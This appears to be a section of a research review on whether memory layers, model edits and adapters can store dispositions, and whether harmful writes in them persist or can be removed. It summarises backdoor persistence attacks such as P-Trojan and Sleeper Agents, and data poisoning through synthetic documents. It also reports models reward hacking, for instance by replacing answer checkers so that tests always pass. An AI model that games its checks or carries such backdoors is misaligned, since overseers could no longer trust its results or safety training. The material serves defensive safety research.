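Here x is the activation that enters the layer, kᵢ is a row of its first weight matrix, vᵢ is the matching row of its second, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each pair of rows is a cell that adds its value, vᵢ, to the output when the input activates its key, kᵢ.

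"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 cells per layer. Graduate students reviewed the 25 sentence openings that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly chosen cells, and found at least one pattern for every cell. Cells in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as openings that end in "substitutes". Cells from the tenth layer upwards responded more to meaning, and one in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

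In the Geva experiment, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer as a whole favoured a word that no single cell favoured. An ordinary layer therefore combines hundreds of values for each token, whereas Lin's memory layer reads 128 slots out of a million. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these cells with sparse autoencoders, the tool that found GPT-4o's toxic persona. It is therefore plausible that some cells respond to a tone or a character, although the patterns Geva found were mostly phrases, topics and relations.

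### Writing one fact by hand

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this view to change single facts. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls a fact. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Keeping the noise, they restored one recorded activation at a time. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from feed-forward layers.

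Their editing method, ROME, changes the second matrix W of one middle feed-forward layer. To make the model treat the physicist Pierre Curie as a doctor, it works in three steps:

1. Average the cell activations at the last token of "Pierre Curie" over many random openings. This gives the key k.
2. Search for an output v that makes the model answer "medicine", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Pierre Curie is a".
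3. Change W so that it turns k into v.

The last step uses the formula

new W = W + b aᵀ, where a = C⁻¹k and b = (v − Wk) / (a · k)

and C measures how strongly ordinary Wikipedia text uses each direction in the layer's input. This has the same form as a rank-1 adapter, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) likewise writes the edit as a column multiplied by a row.

Suppose the input has two numbers, k is (1, 1), and C gives a weight of 4 to the first number, which is common in ordinary text, and 1 to the second. Then a is (0.25, 1). To raise the second output number by 5, b must be (0, 4). A common input of (1, 0) now moves that output by only 1, while (0, 1) moves it by 4. Without C, both would move it by 2.5. Dividing by C makes the edit respond mainly to what is unusual about Curie, much as TF-IDF favours slots that are rarely read on background text.

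After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, a detail it generated from the new fact, but it still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy and astrophysics. Meng, Bau and colleagues then tested 7,500 false facts, one at a time. The edited model rated the new answer more likely than the original for all of them, and for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it rated the right answer more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer instead lowered that figure to 40.4%.

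A successful edit does not prove that the original fact was stored in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between the results of tracing where a fact is stored and the results of editing it.

MEMIT (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*) calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row reduced that accuracy to 0.9%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT also steadily reduces accuracy on neighbouring facts when edits are made one by one.

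### WISE keeps edits in a side memory

ROME and MEMIT rewrite core weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, instead copy the second matrix of one feed-forward layer and make every edit in the copy. For each input, a router chooses between the copy, called the side memory, and the original. It computes

score = length of a · (W_side − W)

where a is the list of cell activations. If the score is above a threshold, set by the lowest score of any edit, the layer uses the side memory.

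Suppose editing has changed the value of the first of three cells by (3, 0) and that of the third by (0, 4). A question about an edited fact that activates the cells at (1, 2, 1) gives a change of (3, 4), a score of 5. An unrelated question that activates them at (0.2, 6, 0) gives a change of (0.6, 0), a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 4, only the first question uses the side memory. The unrelated question activates the second cell strongly, but editing has not changed that cell's value.

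A training penalty lowers the scores of unrelated text and raises those of edited facts. The table shows results on Llama-2-7B after 1,000 sequential edits. GRACE, one of the comparison methods, stores activations for edited questions and swaps in a replacement when a new input closely matches one.

| Method | Edited questions answered as intended | Rewordings answered as intended | Unrelated answers unchanged |
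|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76% | 69% | 8% |
| MEMIT, edits in batches | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE without the routing penalty | 84% | 79% | 72% |
| WISE | 77% | 72% | 100% |

WISE's side memory alone does not keep unrelated answers intact. Without the routing penalty, the share that stays intact falls to 72%. Routing also limits how much WISE can hold. After 3,000 edits, a version with several side memories averaged 73% over the three measures, and would have averaged 82% if it had always picked the right memory.

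GRACE shows why matching a question's exact form is not enough for a disposition, which has to appear in situations that the training data did not contain. WISE handles rewordings, but its penalty trains the router to send everything outside the edits to the original matrix, which would confine a new habit to the subjects of the edits. If the router sent a harmful request on another subject to the original matrix, the model would compute exactly what it did before. Wang, Li and colleagues checked unrelated factual questions and web text, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

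### The case that a memory holds only facts

Lin and colleagues found that sparse memory fine-tuning often selects slots that the model reads when it processes particular names. The model would be unlikely to read those slots when the names are absent from its input.

The TF-IDF rule also keeps training away from slots that nearly all text uses. A disposition such as honesty shows in almost every situation, so it seems to need those slots. Otherwise, training would have to write it again for each subject. If a habit took 25 slots per subject, as the fact about the sitcom cat did, covering 10,000 subjects would take 250,000 slots, a quarter of the table. It would also require training examples from every subject.

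Memory layers improved factual recall more than coding when Berges and colleagues added them during pretraining. In their work on model editing, Meng, Bau and colleagues did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, so even their evidence about ordinary layers covers only simple associations.

Much of this evidence reflects the researchers' choice of training data. Lin and colleagues used sentences about named people and things, so it is unsurprising that the model read the important slots at names. Training on examples of flattery or evasion would presumably change other slots. Lin and colleagues hope that memory layers will let coding agents learn from mistakes and feedback, which would require storing more than facts.

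### Dispositions tied to a context

Many dispositions are responses to a recognisable context. For example, a refusal follows a harmful request, so a key could match such requests and its value could push the reply towards declining. Geva found cells in the upper layers that respond to topics, which suggests that one key can cover many wordings. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editing methods to moral judgements in GPT2-XL. The phrase describing an action replaces the subject's name, and the judgement replaces the fact. A judgement of one action is much narrower than a general moral value, but it has the same key-value form.

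A single key-value pair can also be enough to change a model's behavior broadly. The rank-1 adapter that made a model broadly misaligned is one key and one value, and its key responded to a wide range of inputs. But in a memory layer, the keys stay frozen and each token reads only a few slots, so training has to use slots that the text already reads.

Some of these slots may be common in conversation but rare on the web. Suppose that in a batch of 64 chat examples, the model reads one slot once per example, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the model never reads that slot in the background batches because they lack the marker, the slot's score is (64 / 524,288) × ln(1,001), or about 0.0008, seven times the score of the general-purpose slot in the earlier example. Training could therefore select a slot that the model will read in every future conversation.

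Wu's experiment with an N-gram table gives some evidence that key-value memory can store dispositions, because training on each new language rewrote the rows for the chat template and interfered with all the languages learned earlier. It is less clear whether a changed value at one token can shift a whole reply. Later tokens can use that value through attention, but experiments that change a model's character usually add a direction to its activations at many tokens.

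### Fact edits that shift bias or safety

Edits meant to change only facts can also change other behaviour. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) edited biographical facts with three methods and measured racial, geographic and gender bias. The edited models had trouble retaining accurate knowledge about Asian, African and Middle Eastern people. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) applied various editing methods to several models and found that a few dozen edits compromised safety, even in safety-trained models.

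Overlapping keys could explain part of this. In the worked example, the edit moved a common input by 1 while moving its own subject by 5. Forty edits that each moved the common input by 1 in the same direction would move it by 40. The editing formulas reduce this overlap but do not remove it, and the affected inputs could include a harmful request.

A model that loses its refusals because its weights have become muddled has been damaged rather than given a new disposition, although a user might not notice the difference. Editing can also create a kind of bias if it weakens facts about some groups of people more than facts about others.

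Edits that were themselves biased provide stronger evidence of an actual change in disposition. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) tested three editing methods on five models and found that one biased edit could undermine a model's overall fairness. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), by contrast, describes REMEDI, a method that reduced gender bias about professions, and the improvement carried over to areas where no one had applied the method. Both results suggest that a local change can draw on something general that the model already represents.

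None of these results comes from a sparse memory table. ROME and MEMIT edit a matrix used to process every token, so their edits have many more chances to affect unrelated text than an edit to a memory slot used for few inputs. The results show that a small factual change can spread, but they are weak evidence of how often a change to a memory layer would spread.

### Learning a character from documents

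Researchers can also implant facts by having one model write thousands of documents that treat a claim as true, then training another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the training set was usually 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Its five false claims ranged from cake-baking tips to the composition of Roman concrete.

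*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that such claims took hold better when the documents agreed with one another and stated them directly. The documents' realism and the apparent credibility of their source mattered much less. A model that learns from live use could therefore absorb a claim that many users repeat consistently, even if none of them is a reliable source.

Some recent designs train models on documents to change their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) starts from 11 facts about a fictional setting, chosen so that learning them should lead the model to include a certain marker in its output. Each fact has 75 document types with 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas, and each idea becomes one to ten documents. The researchers train Qwen3.5-27B on these documents with a rank-64 adapter. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trains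 models on documents about a behavioural profile, mixed with general web text.

If this works, a memory table would only need to store a fact that selects a character, such as a claim about how this assistant behaves, rather than the disposition itself. The frozen core can already write as many different characters. The model would have to retrieve the fact at the right moment, which it might do if the slots respond to the assistant's name and the system prompt contains that name.

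In the Tan experiment, training GPT-4.1 on harmless but unpopular tastes made it misaligned, so even harmless content can change a model's character. But the examples were answers expressing a taste, not statements of fact.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training on documents could prevent a change in a model's character. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, and a model that learns to do it can become broadly misaligned (emergent misalignment). The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as helpful because it shows developers which flaws to fix. This did not protect the model from emergent misalignment, though system prompts with a similar purpose did help in other experiments. A prompt is present throughout training, while an implanted belief can matter only if the model uses it. Teaching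 a model a fact about good behaviour therefore does not guarantee that its dispositions will match.

### Adapters that work like memories

The line between an adapter and a memory is partly a matter of description. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Little by Little*, write an adapter's output as

BAx = b₁(a₁ · x) + b₂(a₂ · x) + …

so that each row a of A is a key and each column b of B is a value. In an ordinary adapter, every pair contributes to every input. Their method, MoRAM, adds a few new pairs for each task, freezes the old ones, and uses only the pairs that match the input best. The score of pair i is

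sᵢ = (aᵢ · x) / √((a₁ · x)² + (a₂ · x)² + …)

MoRAM keeps the k highest scores, divides them by a small number called the temperature, and applies softmax to get each pair's weight. In use, it also drops pairs whose scores fall below a threshold.

Suppose four key-value pairs match an input with raw values of 6, 3, 2 and 0. Dividing each value by 7, the square root of the sum of their squares, gives scores of 0.86, 0.43, 0.29 and 0. With k = 2 and a temperature of 0.5, the first two pairs get weights of 0.70 and 0.30. At the temperature of 0.01 that Lu and colleagues chose, the first pair gets almost all the weight.

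When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on eight tasks in turn, including code, school maths and German news, MoRAM ended with an average score of 44.5% and lost 1.4 points on earlier tasks. A single adapter trained throughout scored 34.3% and lost 18.5 points, and O-LoRA scored 42.8% and lost 7.2. None of the eight tasks tests refusals, although this model does refuse some requests.

MoRAM could store a general disposition more easily than sparse memory fine-tuning, because it trains the keys as well as the values. Training can create a key that responds to almost every reply. Competition between pairs limits such a key only on inputs that a more specialised pair matches better. The scores are also relative, so if the four matches were 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0, the scores would be the same as before and the first pair would still get all the weight, though its contribution would be 100 times smaller.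 A pair with a moderate response to everything would therefore get the weight on subjects that no task had covered.

Habits could also spread between tasks through shared key-value pairs. In an image model that Lu and colleagues also trained, one pair responded to aircraft and another to blue sky, and later tasks reused some of the earlier pairs. Reuse helps with skills, but a bias stored in a shared pair would carry over too. Lu and colleagues warn that their method could reinforce biases that are hard to detect, and they recommend logging every update to a pair.

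### Which dispositions a sparse memory could hold

No experiment has tested this directly, but the evidence suggests that a sparse memory should hold a disposition about as easily as a fact if the disposition belongs to a context that is rare in the background text. It should have difficulty holding a disposition that must appear in all text. The table applies this inference to a memory layer that uses TF-IDF with web text as the background.

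| Disposition | Slots it would need | Would training select them? |
|---|---|---|
| Understating the risks of one drug | Those read at the drug's name and related terms | Yes, much as it would for a fact about the drug |
| Flattering the user in every chat | Those read at the chat template and the start of replies | Possibly, because web text rarely reads them |
| A changed tone in all text | Those read on nearly all text | Rarely, because their scores are close to zero |

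Flattery is the most worrying of the three, because a habit confined to chat would look universal to anyone who used the model only through chat. Adding conversations to the background text should make flattery harder to store, but would also make useful conversational skills harder to learn.

Researchers could test the inference with a harmless habit. They could train a chat model with a memory layer to end its replies by stating how confident it is. One version would do this only for chess questions, and another would do it in every reply, with training examples from ten subjects. They would train each version once with web text as the background and once with conversations added, and would train an adapter for comparison. Training should stop when every model has learned the habit equally well on held-out questions like those in its training data.

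The researchers would then count how often the habit appears on chess, on 20 new subjects and in text outside the chat format. If the inference is right, the chess habit will stay mostly within chess, and the general habit will reach new subjects when the background is web text but far fewer when it includes conversations. If the general habit spread equally well with either background, the inference would be wrong, because a general disposition would not depend on the slots that the rule protects.

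The researchers could find where the habit was stored by restoring the old values of only those slots that the model reads at the chat template. If the habit disappeared but the model kept the facts it learned in the same training, those slots had stored the habit. Repeating the test with refusals instead of confidence statements would show whether the result applies to safety training.

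## Harmful writes that persist, and whether they can be removed

A memory table can store harmful habits as well as useful ones, and whatever stops later training from overwriting the useful habits also protects the harmful ones. In experiments, some planted behaviour survived a lot of further training. A developer can remove a whole module, but removing only the harmful part is much harder unless the developer arranged in advance where that part would be stored.

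### Shielding works both ways

Planted behaviour is usually a backdoor, a harmful response that the model gives only when a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the input. If an attacker gets a backdoor into the data that trains a sparse memory table, training stores the response in slots that other text seldom reads, because the trigger is rare. Later batches that never read those slots send them no gradient, so plain gradient descent leaves their values unchanged. Under ordinary fine-tuning, every later batch would move nearly every weight a little, and the backdoor might wear off.

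But no slot is reserved for one piece of material, so later writes can still change the slots used by the harmful one. In Lin's fact experiment, each batch changed 500 of a million slots. If training picked slots at random, any given slot would have a 39% chance of changing at least once in 1,000 batches. In practice the choice of slots depends on the subject, so training on related material would change the slot sooner, and training on unrelated material might never change it. Wu's seven languages interfered with one another through the rows they all used.

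Collisions don't reliably remove harmful writes, though. A later batch moves a slot in whatever direction reduces the error on that batch, which may leave much of the harmful value in place. Collisions also erode harmful writes in the wrong order. A bad habit stored in widely read slots, such as those for the chat template, is exposed to every later update, while a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger is exposed to almost none.

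### How long planted behaviour lasts

The best-known early evidence that harmful writes can persist is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). Its backdoors, which made a model write vulnerable code, stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026).

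Ordinary fine-tuning weakens many backdoors without anyone trying to remove them. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied an attacker who can act only before release. Users then fine-tune the model on clean data, first on the task the attacker targeted and then on tasks from other fields. The effectiveness of existing attacks fell by 50–70% after several rounds, but the team's own attack, P-Trojan, kept over 99% of its effectiveness on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

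P-Trojan searches for trigger words that make the gradient for the backdoor point in a similar direction to the gradient for the clean task. In simplified form, the bound that Cui and colleagues derive for later training is

new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + (β/2)Δ² − cΔ × cosine

where Δ is the size of the later update, β measures how sharply the loss curves, c is a positive constant, and the cosine compares the two gradients. Suppose β is 2, c is 1 and Δ is 0.5. With a cosine of 0.2, the backdoor loss can rise by up to 0.15, so the backdoor may weaken. With a cosine of 0.6, the loss must fall by at least 0.05, so training on clean data strengthens the backdoor. In a test on film reviews, an ordinary backdoor with a cosine of 0.20 fell from 100% success to 70% after clean training, while P-Trojan, with a cosine of 0.60, stayed at 100%.

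Cui and colleagues also conclude that methods designed to reduce forgetting make backdoors last longer, provided the model stays good at the targeted task. They tested full fine-tuning, replay and partial freezing. The last two are related to confinement, but they did not test memory layers or adapters. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes PersistBD, an attack that uses a single LoRA adapter to refine a coding agent that already has a backdoor, so that later training is less likely to conflict with the backdoor.

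No published study appears to report how long a backdoor lasts in a sparse memory table that keeps learning, or how quickly changes to refusals like those in *BadEngram* would decay.

### Undoing an update

The strongest argument for confinement is that a developer can log what a separate module learned, compare its versions, and switch it off or restore an earlier one. Saving versions of a small module takes little storage. The adapters that Hsu and colleagues trained contain 4.2 million numbers, which take up about 8 megabytes at 16 bits each, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the whole model. A developer could save the adapters every day for a year in about 3 gigabytes.

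Saved versions also help the developer find out when a problem began. If a test reveals bad behaviour in today's version, the developer can run the same test on the version from six months ago, then on one halfway between, and so on. About nine tests are enough to search a year of daily versions, as long as the behaviour persisted once it appeared. These tests would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

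Removing one bad update from the middle of a sequence is harder than going back to the version before it. Suppose a number in a memory slot is 1.0, a harmful batch raises it to 1.4, and a useful batch later lowers it to 1.3. Restoring 1.0 also discards the useful change. Subtracting the harmful change of 0.4 gives 0.9, a value that training never produced. The useful change was computed with the harmful one in place, so 0.9 may neither undo the harm nor keep the benefit. Rollback therefore discards more useful training the longer a harmful write goes unnoticed.

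### Training unwanted knowledge into removable parts

Removal would be easier if unwanted material went into its own parameters from the start. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed doing this by masking gradients. The network computes its output as usual, but the training program multiplies some of the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. Suppose an ordinary weight has a gradient of 0.5 and a reserved weight has a gradient of 0.2. For a text on virology, the mask is 0 for the ordinary weight and 1 for the reserved one, so the gradients become 0 and 0.2, and only the reserved weight learns. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

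Labelling only some of the unwanted data can be enough to confine what a model learns from the rest. Cloud and colleagues used the mask in a 303-million-parameter model to send learning about the word "California" to a single position in the activations. Words such as Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with the same position, although the mask had never applied to them. The researchers call this absorption. Once the reserved part helps to predict related text, less error remains for the other weights to correct, so those weights learn less about the subject.

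In a test on a larger model, with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words, including "virus" and "genome", into reserved parts of the model and then deleted those parts. The loss rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text, and tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on two hazardous examples. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous text and 0.03 above it on web text. A rise of 0.18 means that the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability on average, so the effect lasted, but the removal was far from complete.

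Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method as selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They mask the gradients of the weights, because masking activations still lets some unwanted learning reach the ordinary weights. They also run the model with its reserved part switched off on text known to be acceptable, so that it learns to work without that part.

Leakage is the share of unlabelled unwanted text that in effect teaches the ordinary weights. In one experiment, a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and the aim was to remove the Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the model ended up knowing as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007 (0.965 / 144). Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled,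 and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Discarding the labelled text has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the ordinary weights learn from everything the labels miss.

Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then tried to teach it back. This took 350 training steps, the same as for a model that had never seen biology or the neighbouring subjects. It took only 50 steps after representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues' method reduced training efficiency on general knowledge by 5–6%. These models are tiny, and the tests measure prediction loss instead of dangerous skills.

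Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled a related design up to 5 billion parameters, with a separate module for each sensitive subject. When every text had a correct label, LoRA adapters trained on a frozen core did about as well. When half of the data had no label, the modular model after removal knew the unwanted subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for adapters and for data filtering. The second case is more relevant to a model that learns from live use, because it will mostly see unlabelled data. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later instruction or safety training would preserve the separation.

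### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods work during a model's initial training, so they cannot help with a model that is already trained. Jin, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, 2026) start from a trained mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, they copy the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text, and weaken the originals. They then train only the copies on hazardous text and only the original experts on ordinary text. Finally, they delete the copies, much as FlexOlmo's users can leave out an expert.

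Deletion alone left much of the hazardous knowledge in place. On Intern-S2, one of the three models, it lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, from 79.4% to 64.3%, where guessing earns 25%. The full method, called REX, therefore ends with a light round of RMU. The table compares REX with RMU alone, before and after further training on 250 million tokens of general instructions.

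| Model | Original score | REX, before further training | REX, after | RMU alone, before | RMU alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

With RMU alone, most of the removed knowledge came back in all three models, even though the new data contained no life science. Much less came back with REX, but Jin and colleagues had put the hazardous experts back for the further training, to absorb related learning, and removed them again afterwards. A developer can do that before release. Someone who fine-tunes the public model doesn't have those experts, and this comparison does not show how much knowledge would return in that case.

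### Routing a bad habit into its own adapter

Knowledge is fairly easy to label because it has a subject. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried the same approach on a habit, reward hacking. They froze a finished model and added two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor checked each attempt at a task, and if it caught cheating, only the deletable set learned from that attempt. Both sets learned from every other attempt.

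In the main test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat in several ways, such as replacing the program that checks its answer with one that always passes. The monitor could detect only that trick. When the researchers used the monitor to penalise cheating, the model stopped using that trick but learned to remove the rule that each number may appear only once, which it did in about 26% of attempts. With routing, the full model cheated in up to 38% of attempts, but deleting one set of neurons cut cheating of every kind to nearly zero. The remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without routing, deleting the same set left cheating at about 22%.

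Qwen3-32B was also trained on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with routing cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the model before this training and 80% for a version trained without routing. Without such a prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the differences between them were unclear. The test used one training run per method.

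Of these experiments, this one comes closest to producing a confined, removable disposition in a frozen model. Its main weakness is that at least some of the behaviour must be detected. A backdoor that no monitor ever flags would train the deletable and retained neurons alike. Ward and colleagues warn that the method also fails if what the deletable neurons learn from detected cheating does not extend to the undetected kinds. Deleting these neurons can also remove useful skills.

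The method is also harder to apply in live use, because the model that attempts the tasks during training has both sets attached and so has the bad habit. A company that learned from real users this way would have to either serve them that version or serve them the cleaned one, in which case training would no longer match the method that Ward and colleagues tested.

### Keeping the shipped file unchanged

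In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call for a different kind of reversibility. They argue that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, rather than the computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all apply to one exact file. Fine-tuning produces a different file, so the developer has to repeat that work.

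Their method uses the rounding in compressed models. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes plus a scale shared by a group of weights. Suppose neighbouring codes stand for 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Every value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, so a weight can move within that interval, its cell, without changing the stored code. Liu and colleagues train an adapter-like update that cannot leave the cell:

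served weight = stored value + M × tanh(s × u)

where u is the weight's entry in a low-rank matrix product, s is a scaling factor and M is the distance the weight can safely move. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1. With M = 0.05 and s × u = 1, the weight becomes 0.238, which still rounds to 0.20. Even an enormous u could not push it past 0.25.

The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model. On published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, the method stored 83–99% of a set of real facts. Rounding the updated weights returned the original codes in nearly every test, including one on a 27-billion-parameter model. The exceptions were two long training sequences, and in each, one weight out of 1.4 billion rounded to a different code.

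An unchanged file guarantees much less about behaviour. The model that answers users is the stored file plus the update, and Liu and colleagues state that validating the original file does not validate this combined model. In one of their runs, the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by 13.7 points over a sequence of six tasks. In another run, training had gone badly wrong, and forcing every weight back inside its cell still left a useless model, with a perplexity of 2.1 million. Limiting how far each weight moves does not limit how far the model's behaviour can change, because billions of small movements can combine to change the same output.

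Memory cells can store harmful material as well as they store facts. Liu and colleagues wrote facts, but they point out that the method isn't specific to facts and could in principle also store changed behaviour. For a certificate to be meaningful to users, it would have to name both the model file and the update, and someone would have to test the two together. The method does keep a fixed version of the model to return to, and a list of differences from it that an auditor can check.

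Subtraction also stops working after a while. Each task uses up part of the room in the cells. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues put the total capacity at 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first task stored. The developer can then make room by rounding the updated weights into a new file, which Liu and colleagues call consolidation. This step changed 1.1–34.6% of the codes. After that, subtracting the latest update returns only the new file. A harmful write from before the consolidation may be part of the new file's codes, and removing it means going back to the older file.

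Forgetting inside the cells offers little protection against harmful writes. After five later updates, the model still retained 19.3% of what it had learned in the first task. Replaying earlier material raised this to 84.8%, and replay would preserve harmful material just as well.

### Bounded and legible updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 forum sequence on learning in deployed AI agents, separates two properties that confinement tends to make people confuse. An update is bounded if the system cannot drift arbitrarily far from the version that passed pre-release tests. It is legible if a person can read what the system has learned, as with notes in a text file. Both are matters of degree. The risks are greatest when updates are unbounded and opaque, because nobody can then detect a change of goals by reading what the system has learned, or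 simply remove that learning once the system has drifted too far.

By this standard, adapters, memory tables and in-cell updates are opaque because their contents are numbers. They involve a limited number of parameters, but their effects on behaviour are not necessarily limited. A developer can still remove them entirely.

The post also explains why removal before release might not last. The effects of safety training and data filtering have so far lasted because nothing changed the model afterwards. A system that learns in use can learn what its developer filtered out or deleted. An attacker could also supply harmful examples one at a time, which a filter would be less likely to notice than a complete fine-tuning dataset. Deleting an expert that holds dangerous biology knowledge therefore protects a frozen model better than one that keeps learning from biology papers.

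Text notes make filtering easier, because a filter can examine what the system kept as well as what it saw. They also carry a risk, because an agent can copy a text file to another agent more easily than it can copy weights, and they may not be enough for the hardest work. The post suggests that companies will probably avoid offering unbounded, opaque learners to the public, but that open-source versions or a large gap in ability could lead them to do so.

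A developer who needs the model to learn in its weights could save the training text for each update with the module. That would make a suspicious update easier to trace, and retraining without the offending text would avoid the subtraction problem in the slot example. But reading the text might not reveal everything the module learned from it, as with the models trained on insecure code.
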